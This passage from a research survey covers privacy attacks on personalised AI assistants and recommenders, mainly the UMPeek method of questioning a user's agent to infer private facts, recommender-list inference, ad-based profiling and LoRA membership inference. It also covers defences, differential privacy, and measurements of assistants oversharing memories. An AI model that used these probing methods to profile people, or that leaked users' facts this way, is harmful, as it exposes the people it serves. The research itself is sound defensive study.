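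However, a random code is a poor stand-in for a private fact. A program that summarises conversations is more likely to keep a user's diet than a meaningless code, because the diet will be useful later. The researchers acknowledge that real secrets have meaning and that a system can paraphrase them, which a test for exact copies can't detect. The small drop in accuracy also shows that the summaries kept most of the user information the agents needed.

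### How three suggestions can reveal a diet

Suppose a restaurant deals with the assistant in the running example and wants to know whether its user is vegetarian. Let V mean that the user is vegetarian and s mean that the assistant makes a vegetarian suggestion. Before the exchange, the restaurant puts the probability of V at 10%. It also knows that the assistant makes a vegetarian suggestion with probability 0.9 if the user is vegetarian and 0.2 if not. After one such suggestion, Bayes' rule gives

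P(V | s) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09 / 0.27 ≈ 33%

The user is still more likely to eat meat than not. After three independent vegetarian suggestions, the result is

P(V | s, s, s) = (0.1 × 0.9³) / (0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.2³) = 0.0729 / 0.0801 ≈ 91%

although the assistant never mentioned the user's diet. Each suggestion multiplies the odds that the user is vegetarian by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A fourth suggestion that wasn't vegetarian would divide the odds by 8 and bring the probability back down to 56%.

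The calculation works only if the suggestions are independent. If the assistant suggests the same vegetarian café three times because it is the nearest place to the office, the second and third suggestions leave the probability at 33%. A careful attacker would therefore ask about different things, such as a restaurant, a catering order and a recipe.

The attacker also needs rough estimates of the 0.9 and the 0.2, and could get them by sending the same requests to an assistant with an invented profile. If the two numbers were equal, the suggestions would reveal nothing about the user's diet, but they also wouldn't take it into account. Differential privacy is meant to keep the ratio between such numbers close to 1.

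### Purchases inferred from public lists

An attacker may not need to see the outputs meant for the victim. Many sites publish a list of related items beside each product, such as Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought". Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues (2011) showed in *You Might Also Like* that changes in these lists can reveal what a particular person bought, even though the lists combine the behaviour of thousands or millions of people.

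The attacker starts with some items that the target has bought, perhaps from the target's public reviews, and checks their related-items lists regularly. When the target buys something new, the site's software treats it as slightly more similar to everything the target bought before. Princeton CITP's *You Might Also Like*, a blog post by the same researchers, gives the example of a Mozart fan who listens to a Justin Bieber song and so makes the two seem more alike. The new item may therefore climb several of the lists at about the same time. In its simplest form, the score for a candidate item t is

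score(t) = the number of known items whose lists t has just entered or climbed

and the attacker concludes that the target bought t if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

Lists for obscure items are better evidence because one purchase can change them, while a bestseller's list usually changes because of a wider trend. Known items from different genres also help, since few other people will have bought the same combination. Two seasons of the same television series are little more useful than one, because most people who watched the first also watched the second.

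Calandrino and colleagues tested the attack on LibraryThing, where people catalogue their books. They chose three very active users, took 200 books from each user's collection as the known items and watched the lists for four months. They made 58 inferences per user with a low threshold, of which 50% were correct, and only 6 with a high threshold, of which 90% were correct. Many of the mistakes probably came from the accounts of public libraries, which hold thousands of books and can include everything in the target's collection.

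Results on other sites depended on how much the site published and how often it updated. Hunch, a recommendation site that asked its users personal questions, published detailed statistics about pairs of answers. The researchers inferred a third of five volunteers' secret answers there without error. Last.fm, a music service, updated its lists only once during the experiment, and 21% of the 2,612 inferences for one listener were correct. In a simulation with film ratings from 10,000 Netflix users, the attack found 4.5% of active users' new ratings at 90% accuracy.

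On Amazon, the researchers could confirm an inference only if the customer later reviewed the product. In one case, a gay-themed film entered the related-items lists for five products that a customer had reviewed. The algorithm inferred that he had bought the film, and he reviewed it within a month. This revealed little about him because he had already publicly reviewed many similar films, but the method doesn't depend on customers being open about their purchases.

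The attack reveals more about a target than a guess based on what similar people buy. In a test with simulated Hunch users, it got about 74% of the secret answers right, compared with 34% for a method that predicted them from the known answers. It worked best on obscure items, which ordinary prediction tends to miss. Larger sites are generally safer, because each purchase changes their lists less.

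### Fake accounts that copy the target

Another version of the attack uses fake accounts, as shilling does, but to learn about a real user instead of influencing one. It works on recommenders that find the k users most similar to a person and suggest what those users bought. Suppose k is 5 and the attacker knows eight dishes that Ana, the vegetarian in the earlier food-delivery example, has ordered. The attacker creates five accounts and orders those eight dishes from each. The five users most similar to any fake account will then probably be the other four fakes and Ana.

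The fake accounts have ordered only those eight dishes, so any other dish the app recommends to them must come from Ana's history. Calandrino and colleagues estimate that about eight known items would be enough on a site with hundreds of thousands of users, though they did not test this version of the attack. On a site that lets people change their ratings, the attacker could reuse the same accounts to target someone else.

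Sites can make both attacks harder, though the defences have drawbacks. Shorter lists help because a single purchase mostly affects the lower positions. Updating obscure items only a few times a year would also help, but the site would be slow to notice when one became popular. A reader of the Princeton post suggested adding random noise to the recommendations. Calandrino replied that noise would make inference harder but that, without a formal guarantee, someone might still find an attack that worked.

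Someone who can see the target's own recommendations has more information to draw inferences from. *On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure* (Xin, 2022) describes a model that infers a user's past clicks from the items a recommender is currently showing them. The proposed defence replaces some of those items with random or popular ones, which would also make the recommendations less relevant.

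### What a stream of ads reveals

The ads a person sees depend on a profile and can reveal facts the person never posted. In 2022 Meta stopped advertisers from targeting people directly by political belief, religion, health causes or sexual orientation. Its software still learns who responds to which ads, so the ads people see can still correlate with those traits.

Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tested how much a language model could learn about people from only the ads they saw. Australian volunteers had installed a browser plug-in that recorded the ads in their Facebook feeds between 2021 and 2023, and had answered questions about themselves. The study used 435,314 ad views by 891 of them. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no special training for the task, described each ad, guessed the person's characteristics from each browsing session, and combined its notes from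 all the sessions into a final guess.

| Characteristic | Model correct | Commonest answer in national data | Commonest answer among the volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.9% | 36.5% | 63.5% |
| Age (7 brackets) | 41.2% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Education (3 levels) | 44.9% | 21.8% | 42.0% |
| Employment (3 types) | 62.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Party preference (5 options) | 39.9% | 3.1% | 37.1% |
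| Income (12 brackets) | 9.1% | 9.3% | 16.5% |

The last two columns show how often a person would be right by giving everyone the same answer. For party preference, always guessing Labor would have been right 37% of the time, almost as often as the model. Chen, Tag and colleagues emphasise the comparison with national data. That comparison makes the model's result look striking because the national answer was the Liberal–National Coalition, which only 3% of these volunteers supported.

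The model did learn something about politics, because it correctly classified some supporters of smaller groups. It scored 24% on a measure that gives all five options equal weight, while always guessing Labor would score about 11%. For education and employment, it was also only a few points better than always guessing the most common answer. The ads revealed much more about age and gender, and the age guesses were off by less than one bracket on average.

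The low cost of inferring private facts with a model may matter more than the accuracy. Six people viewing the ads from 100 browsing sessions were right about education 34% of the time and about employment 38% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 51% and 53% of the time. The researchers estimate that a model costs 223 times less than human judges and works 52 times faster. An attacker could therefore profile very many people and accept many mistakes, but anyone who relied on the result for a single person would often be wrong.

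Few outsiders can see all the ads a person is shown. An advertiser normally sees only how its own ads perform. The most realistic observer is the maker of a browser extension, such as an ad blocker, coupon finder or page translator, which can't work without permission to read web pages. The volunteers' plug-in collected its data this way. A dishonest extension could usually read the rest of the Facebook page too, including posts and names, so the ads would only add to what it already had. Chen, Tag and colleagues argue that collecting ads is less likely to alarm extension reviewers than collecting a full browsing history.

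### Questioning a user's agent

Unlike a passive observer of ads, a business partner that deals with a user's agent can choose what to ask. In September 2026, Li and colleagues presented UMPeek, an attack that such a partner can carry out using only ordinary requests.

The attacker first uses the service's public description to list the choices the agent must make, such as cuisine, price and diet, then sends a request that leaves them open. If the agent picks vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned diet, the attacker hypothesises that the user is vegetarian. The attacker disregards choices that the request dictated and passing remarks that don't affect the result.

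Next, the attacker repeats the request to see whether the agent makes the same choice. The attacker then switches to another task, such as arranging catering, again without specifying a diet. A vegetarian menu supports the hypothesis that the user is vegetarian, while a meat-heavy one contradicts it. Changing the task gives more independent evidence than asking about lunch three times because it helps rule out a local cause, such as a neighbourhood full of vegetarian cafés. After each reply, the attacker picks the request most likely to distinguish between the remaining explanations.

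In UMPeek, the attacker accepts a hypothesis if at least one concrete choice supports it, no comparable choice contradicts it and a later reply agrees with it. One reply is enough if the agent openly connects the choice to the user. If two conflicting explanations still fit at the end, the attacker accepts neither. The attacker uses these rules instead of calculating probabilities.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on four benchmarks. PersonaMem-v2 consists of multiple-choice questions, PersonaLens of everyday tasks for an assistant, ETAPP of tasks that require tools, and LoCoMo of questions about long conversations. The team ran each benchmark with three memory systems, for a total of 48,969 cases, and let the attacker send up to 16 follow-up requests. They scored recovery as

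F1 = 2m / (r + g)

where r is the number of relevant facts in the profile, g is the number of guesses and m is the number of guesses that match a fact. If the profile holds four relevant facts and two of the attacker's four guesses are right, the score is 0.5. A second score measures how well the guesses predict the agent's choices in other tasks.

| Attack | Original purpose | Facts recovered (F1) | Later choices predicted |
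|---|---|---|---|
| UMPeek | Inferring a profile from choices | 0.619 | 0.289 |
| PIE | Inferring personal details | 0.100 | 0.147 |
| AttrInf | Inferring personal details | 0.100 | 0.144 |
| Imprompter | Misusing an agent's tools | 0.053 | 0.084 |
| IPI | Prompt injection | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| LLM-PBE | Testing models for privacy leaks | 0.018 | 0.051 |
| ADAM | Extracting memory | 0.002 | 0.003 |
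| PLeak | Extracting hidden instructions | 0.001 | 0.000 |

UMPeek outperformed the extraction attacks partly because of the test's rules. Extraction attacks try to copy text, and the agent in this test blocked access to its text. The results show that a defence can block extraction very well and still do almost nothing to prevent inference.

A fairer comparison is with a version of UMPeek that asks a fixed series of questions. On a smaller, balanced set of cases, the fixed version scored 0.281 and the full one 0.651, with about 15 follow-ups each, so choosing each question based on earlier replies more than doubled the score. Using only the text of the first reply gave a score of 0.003. Even so, over a third of the claims the full attack accepted were wrong. Li and colleagues also chose benchmarks in which personal information could affect the answer, which is not the case in many real exchanges,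 such as confirming the time of a booking.

### UMPeek on real services

Li and colleagues also attacked three commercial memory services, Google's Vertex AI Memory Bank, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Memory and the Mem0 Platform. They gave each service the histories of invented people and selected 20 facts that it had definitely kept. With at most three requests per fact, UMPeek averaged 0.500 across the services, against 0.180 for the best of the other attacks. Its lead was clear on Amazon and Mem0 but could have been due to chance on Google, where the margins of error overlapped.

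One request to the Mem0 agent was for lesser-known places to visit in Iceland. The agent favoured places good for photographs, and UMPeek correctly inferred that the user liked travel photography. The attack also worked on the personal agent OpenClaw. In all 25 OpenClaw cases, the agent's first reply contained a choice that matched the stored preference, so the attacker didn't need follow-ups.

The OpenClaw result is weak evidence of how much of a whole profile would leak. The team checked 206 facts about the invented people, but OpenClaw had stored only 28 of them, and the 25 cases came from those 28. A fact that the agent never stored, or that had no bearing on the request, couldn't have influenced the reply.

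### Three defences and their cost

Li and colleagues tested three defences against an attacker that adapted to the replies that got through. PrivacyChecker checks whether the information in a reply is appropriate to share with the recipient. The Theory-of-Mind defence assesses what the recipient could work out from the reply. Stateful Counterfactual Exposure Control compares the agent's choice with the one it would have made without the profile. It adds up the differences over successive requests and withholds further choices once the total passes a limit.

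Each cell in the table gives the attacker's F1 score, which should be low, followed by the agent's task score, which should be high. The benchmarks measure task success differently, so task scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | PrivacyChecker | Theory-of-Mind | Stateful Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem-v2 | 0.32 / 0.66 | 0.45 / 0.68 | 0.26 / 0.48 |
| PersonaLens | 0.50 / 0.27 | 0.63 / 0.24 | 0.17 / 0.16 |
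| ETAPP | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.39 | 0.28 / 0.36 |
| LoCoMo | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.40 | 0.04 / 0.29 |

The Theory-of-Mind defence preserved the most usefulness and gave the least protection. It had the best task score on three benchmarks and was 14% below the best on PersonaLens, but the attacker still recovered about 90% as much private information as with no defence. PrivacyChecker cut recovery to about 65% of the undefended level. It barely lowered task scores on PersonaMem-v2 and PersonaLens, but its scores were 70% below the best on ETAPP and 76% below on LoCoMo. On LoCoMo it nearly stopped the attack, apparently because it also blocked most of the useful answers.

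The counterfactual defence reduced the average F1 score the most, to 0.187. Its task scores were between 9% and 43% below the best in each row. These percentages are relative only to other defences, so the losses relative to an undefended agent are probably larger. Li and colleagues found no setting of the limit that both stopped recovery completely and matched the task scores of an undefended agent.

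Even this defence left the attacker with useful information. On ETAPP, the recovered facts predicted the agent's later choices slightly better than those recovered under the other two defences. Adding up evidence over several requests contributed little to the defence. Removing it raised the attacker's F1 score on a smaller sample only from 0.179 to 0.190, while removing the comparison with an unpersonalised choice raised it to 0.242. The comparison helps because it identifies the choices that the profile has changed, but those are often the choices that make personalisation useful.

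### Leaks from weights trained on one person

Per-user fine-tuning stores the profile in a small set of add-on weights, so there is no written profile for an attacker to request. An attacker who sees only the outputs can still try to infer private facts from them, as with any other profile, but one who steals the file of weights can do more. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that such a file may take up only a few megabytes and holds what the model learned from the user's data, separate from the shared model. Training on a small amount of text can also make the model memorise exact passages, which a thief may be able to reconstruct.

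A thief can also test whether the user's data contained a particular text, which researchers call membership inference. A simple version calculates

s(x) = L(shared model, x) − L(personalised model, x)

where L measures how badly a model predicts the text x. Suppose the thief suspects that the user has written a certain sentence in a job application. If the personalised model predicts it much better than the shared one does, s(x) is high and the sentence was probably in the training data. The method can confirm a guess, but the thief has to supply the guess.

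*LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested fifteen membership inference attacks on LoRA, the most widely used kind of add-on weights. Five of them used the original model for comparison, and access to it made the leak worse. Attackers can often get that model because many developers build on models that anyone can download. Of four defences, only two reduced the leak and kept the model useful: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and leaving certain layers untrained. The study is aimed at companies that offer specialised models, so it is only indirect evidence about weights trained on one person's messages.

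Add-on weights may memorise less than a fully fine-tuned model would, since research cited in *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) shows that they absorb less new material. For the user, though, the amount memorised matters less than the fact that all of it comes from one person.

Some systems let people share their weights, which gives other users a way to attack the people who share. To protect them, the designers of *Personalized Pieces* (2024) have people share only a small portion of their add-on weights, and the system assembles models for others from these pieces. The survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) lists later experiments that use membership inference to measure the risk to people who share weights this way.

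*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) replaces each person's add-on weights with eight numbers that adjust components shared by all users. Eight numbers can't hold the text of an email, so stealing them should reveal far less than stealing a full set of weights. They could still be enough to make an assistant favour vegetarian restaurants, and a restaurant that asked the assistant the right questions could notice that preference.

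## Whether a personalised output can hide the data behind it

All three defences against UMPeek either left much of the profile exposed or made the agent less useful. A short argument suggests that other defences will have the same problem:

1. A personalised output is useful because it depends on the profile.
2. Somebody other than the user can see the output.
3. Anyone who sees an output that depends on the profile can infer something about the profile.

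A personalised output has to depend on some of the user's data, but a useful one rarely depends on the whole profile or on exact details. For example, the instruction "avoid sugary dishes" may be enough without the diagnosis behind it.

Whether anyone besides the user sees a personalised output depends on the application. If a phone ranks songs for its owner and never reports the result, nobody else sees it. But an agent that books a table has to tell the restaurant, and an ad platform has to know which ads it showed to charge for them.

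The claim about inference is true, but it leaves out how much an observer can infer. In the earlier example, three vegetarian suggestions made the restaurant 91% sure of the user's diet only because the assistant made such suggestions much less often to meat-eaters. Differential privacy measures how much an output can reveal.

### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. A system M that makes some of its choices at random is ε-differentially private if

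Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set of outputs S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. If ε is 0, that person's data makes no difference. A larger ε allows a larger difference.

Suppose a food app would show Ana a certain vegetarian café 1% of the time if she had a different profile. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so the app can show it at most 2.7% of the time under her real profile, however well the café suits her.

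The formula also limits what an observer can conclude, because seeing the output can change the odds of a guess by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1, a restaurant that initially thinks there is a 10% chance the user is vegetarian can't raise that estimate above 23%. The assistant in the earlier example avoided vegetarian food 80% of the time for meat-eaters and 10% of the time for vegetarians. The ratio is 8, so its ε per suggestion was the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1.

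Privacy loss adds up over repeated outputs. Three suggestions at ε = 1 each have a total ε of up to 3, which could raise the restaurant's confidence from 10% to 69%. To keep the total at 1, the assistant would have to use ε = 1/3 for each suggestion. When choosing between a vegetarian dish and a meat dish, it could then match the user's diet only 58% of the time.

The protection a given ε provides depends on what counts as one person's data, which may be everything in a profile, one visit to a website or a single link in a social network. If a system protects each link at ε = 0.1, someone with 150 links has a combined ε of up to 15, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about three million.

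### Recommendations based on other people's links

Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma (2011), in *Personalized Social Recommendations*, proved that some recommenders can't be both accurate and private. They studied systems that use only a network of links, such as friendships and purchases. In their model, the attacker is the person who receives the recommendation, and the secret is a link between others. For example, if someone has only one friend and gets recommendations based on friends' purchases, they can tell what that friend bought.

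Accuracy here is the average usefulness of a system's recommendations divided by the usefulness of the best possible recommendation. Usefulness might be the number of friends that the recipient and the recommended person share. The proof assumes that usefulness depends only on the pattern of links, that a few candidates are much more useful than the rest, and that the system recommends more useful candidates more often.

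An accurate system must usually recommend one of the few good candidates, which leaves very little probability for the millions of poor ones. At least one poor candidate, x, therefore has a tiny chance. Now suppose that adding t links would make x the best candidate, for instance by connecting x to all the recipient's friends. An accurate system would then have to recommend x fairly often. But differential privacy lets each new link multiply the probability of recommending x by at most e^ε, so t links can multiply it by at most e^(εt). If that factor is too small, the system can't be accurate on both networks. The result is

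accuracy ≤ 1 − c(n − k) / [n − k + (k + 1)e^(εt)]

where n is the number of candidates and k is the number whose usefulness is more than 1 − c times that of the best.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues give the example of a network with 400 million members, where c is 0.99, k is 100 and t is 150. At ε = 0.1, no system can guarantee an accuracy above 46%. The limit depends heavily on t. For a recipient with few friends, ten new links might be enough to make x the best candidate, and the formula then caps accuracy below 2% even at ε = 1. With 150 links, the formula hardly restricts accuracy once ε reaches 0.2.

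The researchers also tested two standard ways of adding randomness on a network of 7,115 Wikipedia users who had taken part in votes on administrators, and on a sample of 96,403 Twitter accounts. The two methods performed almost identically. At ε = 1, 45% of Wikipedia users got recommendations with an accuracy below 10%, and 98% of Twitter users got less than 1%. According to the formula, 95% of Twitter users could not get even 3% from any private method. Raising ε to 3 helped little, as over 95% of Twitter users still got less than 10%.

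People with few links fared worst, although they have the most to gain from good recommendations. The results apply to systems that use only links and treat every link as secret. A system that also used the recipient's own history or descriptions of the items could do better, because it wouldn't depend entirely on other people's secret links.

### Why another study found little trade-off

Gilbert, Liu and Yu (2015), in *On Differentially Private Online Collaborative Recommendation Systems*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In their model, a news site publishes a few new articles in each round, and every voter votes for one. The site recommends an article to a reader, who reports whether they liked it. The reader is again the attacker, but the secret is now any one voter's full voting history.

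In the simplest case, the reader likes exactly one article per round and P voters always agree with the reader. Over T rounds, the expected number of bad recommendations is then at least

½ × T × e^(−Pε)

Suppose two readers have agreed so far but disagree about today's articles, and each has P like-minded voters in the crowd. The site can't tell the readers apart, so for one of them it must be wrong at least half the time. Removing the P voters who disagree with that reader should make errors less likely, but each removal can reduce the chance of an error by a factor of at most e^ε.

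With 1,000 rounds and ε = 0.1, a reader with ten like-minded voters must expect at least 184 bad recommendations. With 100 such voters, the minimum expected number falls to 0.02. The site can closely match a large group's preferences without revealing much about any one member.

By "little trade-off", Gilbert and colleagues mean that better recommendations barely increase the ε a site needs. Random recommendations need no ε at all. Once the site does substantially better than random, it needs an ε of roughly

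(D + R + log T) / P

ignoring constant factors. D is the number of rounds in which the reader likes more than one article, and R is the number of times a like-minded voter may vote for something the reader dislikes. Their algorithm gives nearly the best possible recommendations with an ε only a logarithmic factor above this minimum. It gradually stops counting voters who disagree with the reader's feedback, and bases each recommendation on the remaining voters' shares of the vote.

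The minimum can still be high for a reader with unusual tastes, whose P is small, or for one who likes many things, whose D is large. So "little trade-off" doesn't mean that privacy is easy to achieve for everyone.

The two studies are compatible because their settings differ. The news site chooses among a few articles and learns from feedback over many rounds, while the social network chooses among millions of candidates in one attempt. More importantly, the news site can rely on many similar voters, whereas a few links may decide a social recommendation. In both cases, the necessary ε is roughly a logarithm divided by the number of voters or links behind the recommendation. The result for the news site is more hopeful even though hiding all of a voter's votes is harder than hiding one link.

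### Joint differential privacy

Both studies protect other people from the recipient. Neither hides the recipient's own tastes, and Gilbert and colleagues see no need to, because the voters receive nothing that could reveal them. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, turned this kind of protection into a general definition, joint differential privacy. For each user i,

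Pr[M(D)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′)₋ᵢ ∈ S]

where D and D′ differ only in user i's data, and M(D)₋ᵢ means the outputs that everyone except user i receives. The limit holds even if all the other users compare what they got. User i's own output, as *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) explains, can depend on their data in any way at all.

*Coordination Complexity* (2015) describes a simple method in which the system publishes a differentially private summary of everyone's data, and each user combines it with their own. For example, a food app could publish a slightly noisy table of which dishes people tend to order together, and Ana's phone could use the table with her full order history. Her suggestions could be as vegetarian as she liked. If the privacy guarantee covered her whole history and ε were small enough, the app would also resist attacks that use fake accounts to copy her known orders.

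Joint differential privacy, which protects users only from one another, reduces accuracy far less than ordinary differential privacy. In *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits*, Shariff and Sheffet (2018) studied systems that learn by trial and error what to offer each visitor. They measured the total reward such a system loses because it doesn't know the best offers from the start. Under ordinary differential privacy with a small ε (below about 0.69), this loss grows in proportion to the number of visits, so the system never learns to personalise well. Under joint differential privacy, the loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of visits, so a hundred times as many visits cause only about ten times the loss. *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends such results to a broader class of systems, whose losses under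 joint differential privacy nearly match those without any privacy protection.

Joint differential privacy doesn't protect a user when an outsider sees that user's own output. Shariff and Sheffet note that their system's offer reveals information about the current visitor, because it depends on that visitor's data. If Ana's agent asks a restaurant for a vegetarian menu, joint differential privacy doesn't limit what the restaurant can infer. It also doesn't limit what people can infer from her suggestions if she posts a screenshot of them.

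### Adding noise to the user's own output

If an outsider must see the output, the system can make the choice of output partly random. Laro, Chen and colleagues at Apple designed such a system for ads in *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* (2023). An ad platform needs exact counts to bill advertisers, so it can't add noise to the counts afterwards. In their design, the server sends candidate ads to the phone, the phone scores them using private data, and a random process picks one to show.

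One such process is randomised response, which dates from surveys in the 1960s. With a candidates, it picks the best-scoring one with probability

e^ε / (a − 1 + e^ε)

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With 100 ads, the best one appears 2.7% of the time at ε = 1 and 60% at ε = 5. With ten ads, the figures are 23% and 94%. Sending fewer candidates therefore makes the choice more accurate, but it also increases the risk of leaving out the ad that suits the user best.

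In offline tests with advertising data from Alibaba and Apple, the randomised system performed worse at ε = 1 than one with no personalisation. At ε = 5 it came close to full personalisation, but an observer's odds could then change by a factor of 148, enough to raise a 10% suspicion to 94%. Laro and colleagues therefore propose mixing reports from many phones before they reach the server, so that it can count ads without linking them to the people who saw them. Their method doesn't hide clicks or purchases.

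*DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) had better results with an assistant's memory. Its example is a meal-planning app that could infer diabetes from an assistant's repeated low-sugar suggestions. In the proposed system, trusted software reads the user's notes and picks from a fixed list of ways to answer, such as "blood-sugar-conscious". The choice is random but favours options that suit the user, and the language model sees only the option chosen. Every condition that the notes might reveal has a fixed ε, and each choice uses up part of it. When too little remains, the assistant gives generic advice.

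The researchers created pairs of memories that differed only in the notes about one protected fact, then trained a program to tell the resulting conversations apart. The program scored between 0.46 and 0.56 after 16 requests with a total ε of 2, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored between 0.68 and 0.94 when the language model could read the notes themselves. A judge model rated how well the replies took relevant facts into account:

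| What the language model received | Score for relevant personalisation (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| A generic instruction | 0.37–0.43 |
| The user's notes | 0.35–0.53 |
| A privately chosen way to answer | 0.50–0.57 |

These results are good evidence that coarse information can be enough for useful advice, although the models were small and the main test used synthetic memories. The proven guarantee is weaker than the test scores suggest, since ε = 2 would still allow a 10% suspicion to rise to 45%. It also requires somebody to list every note that might reveal a condition, and it doesn't cover the searches many assistants use, which select notes by their content.

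The randomness is essential. When Kim and colleagues always used the best-scoring option, the program's score rose from 0.49 to 0.75. No finite ε applied, because a single option can distinguish two users if it is certain for one and impossible for the other.

Other methods limit what reaches the model or how much of it the model uses. *Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users mark facts as shared or withheld. Before sending the profile to an outside model, the system replaces withheld facts with randomly chosen broad categories, such as "Managers" for an occupation. One version kept 89% of the shared facts, and its measured disclosure of withheld facts never exceeded 35% for any ε from 2 to 8,192. The formula gives no practical protection at the upper end of that range, so most of the protection probably came from the broad categories.

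Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, work on the output one token at a time. The model predicts the next token with the private details and again without them, and the system mixes the two predictions:

p = λ × p(with details) + (1 − λ) × p(without details)

The method, designed for rewriting sensitive documents, uses the largest λ that keeps the mixture within a set distance of the prediction made without the details. When Li, Peng and colleagues applied it to user profiles written as ordinary text, it gave more useful answers than their own system, but disclosure rose to 73% at high values of ε.

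### Which observers deployed systems keep out

Companies can also protect the data before it produces an output. In differentially private training, which Laro and colleagues treat as an established technique, each device limits the size of the changes it sends to a shared model and adds noise to them. On-device personalisation keeps the profile and the calculation on the user's phone. Confidential computing runs models too large for a phone on servers designed to stop even the operator from reading the data.

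| Protection | Who it keeps out | Who can still learn about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | People who study the shared model to learn about someone whose data trained it | Anyone who sees outputs based on the user's current profile |
| On-device personalisation | The provider's servers, as long as the phone doesn't report the output | Anyone who receives the output |
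| Confidential computing | The operator of the servers | Anyone who receives the output |

Apple's current assistant runs partly on the phone and partly on servers. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Siri announced in June 2026 uses a custom version of Google's Gemini model and a three-tier privacy design. Apple's servers for these requests, called Private Cloud Compute, have the same aim as confidential computing. In an interview that the German site MacTechNews covered in *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, Apple executives said that the servers don't store requests, that Apple can't read them and that outside researchers can check this.

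These promises concern Apple and its servers. Sullivan (2026) points out in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that the new Siri needs deep access to personal data to run errands across apps. If Siri asks a restaurant for a vegetarian menu, the restaurant learns as much from the request as it would without Apple's protections.

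## Disclosure in the wrong context or to the wrong person

Most users who ask an assistant to book a vegetarian meal want the restaurant to know about their diet, but they would not want the assistant to mention their illness to a landlord. An assistant may reveal a true memory in the wrong setting even when nobody has tricked it, usually because of the model's choice of what to write. One user's notes may also be shown to another user, often because of a fault in the software around the model.

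### What makes a disclosure appropriate

Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of contextual integrity in 2004, under which a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting where the information was shared. In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026) labels test cases using the theory's five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the conditions under which the information is passed on). Changing any of these can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation.

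Suppose the user in the running example asks the assistant to write and send three messages. One asks a landlord to renew a lease, one tells an employer about a day off for treatment, and one describes new symptoms to a doctor. All three are about the user.

| Stored fact | Landlord | Employer | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian diet | Leave out | Leave out | Include if it may bear on the symptoms |
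| Health condition | Leave out | Give the date of the absence, not the diagnosis | Include |
| Job search | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |

Whether a disclosure is appropriate also depends on the conditions under which the information is shared. If the user asks the employer for lighter duties, the personnel department may need to know something about the illness, on condition that it keeps this confidential. If the department then tells the user's colleagues, it breaks that condition, even though it is sharing the same fact about the same person.

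An assistant can't solve this problem by marking health facts as private, because it would then withhold them from the user's doctor too. Differential privacy doesn't solve it either, because it limits how much an output can reveal to anyone, whereas contextual integrity depends on whether a particular recipient should have a particular fact.

### How often assistants overshare

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of judgement with ten invented people. A language model wrote each profile around three life events, such as a promotion or an affair, and added facts about health, money, legal matters and other parts of life. A profile held about 147 facts and came with about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. The model being tested received the whole profile, in the format ChatGPT used for its memories, and had to write a message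 to a named recipient.

GPT-5 labelled the thousands of pairs of facts and tasks because doing it by hand would have taken too long. It answered as three types of people, one very protective of privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. The researchers sampled ten answers for each type and kept a label only if all of them agreed. The average task had 6.7 facts that the message needed and 83.7 that it should have left out.

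| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Some of the leaks were serious. A message to a landlord disclosed that the user's nursing licence had been suspended. Another gave a workplace benefits coordinator the user's divorce case number, and a third, to an emergency room, mentioned a $3,500 bonus that the user's employer was withholding.

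The leak rates are easy to misread, because a fact counts as leaked if it appears even once in any task where it doesn't belong, over five attempts at each task. If p is the chance that one message leaks a fact, the chance of at least one leak in n independent messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

By the averages above, a typical fact was off limits in about 26 tasks, so it had roughly 130 chances to leak. If every chance carried the same probability p of a leak, a p of only 0.2% would produce GPT-5's 25% rate. Real leaks must have clustered in certain tasks, but most messages revealed few forbidden facts. The measure suits a long-term assistant because the user can't take back even one disclosure. With one attempt per task, GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40.

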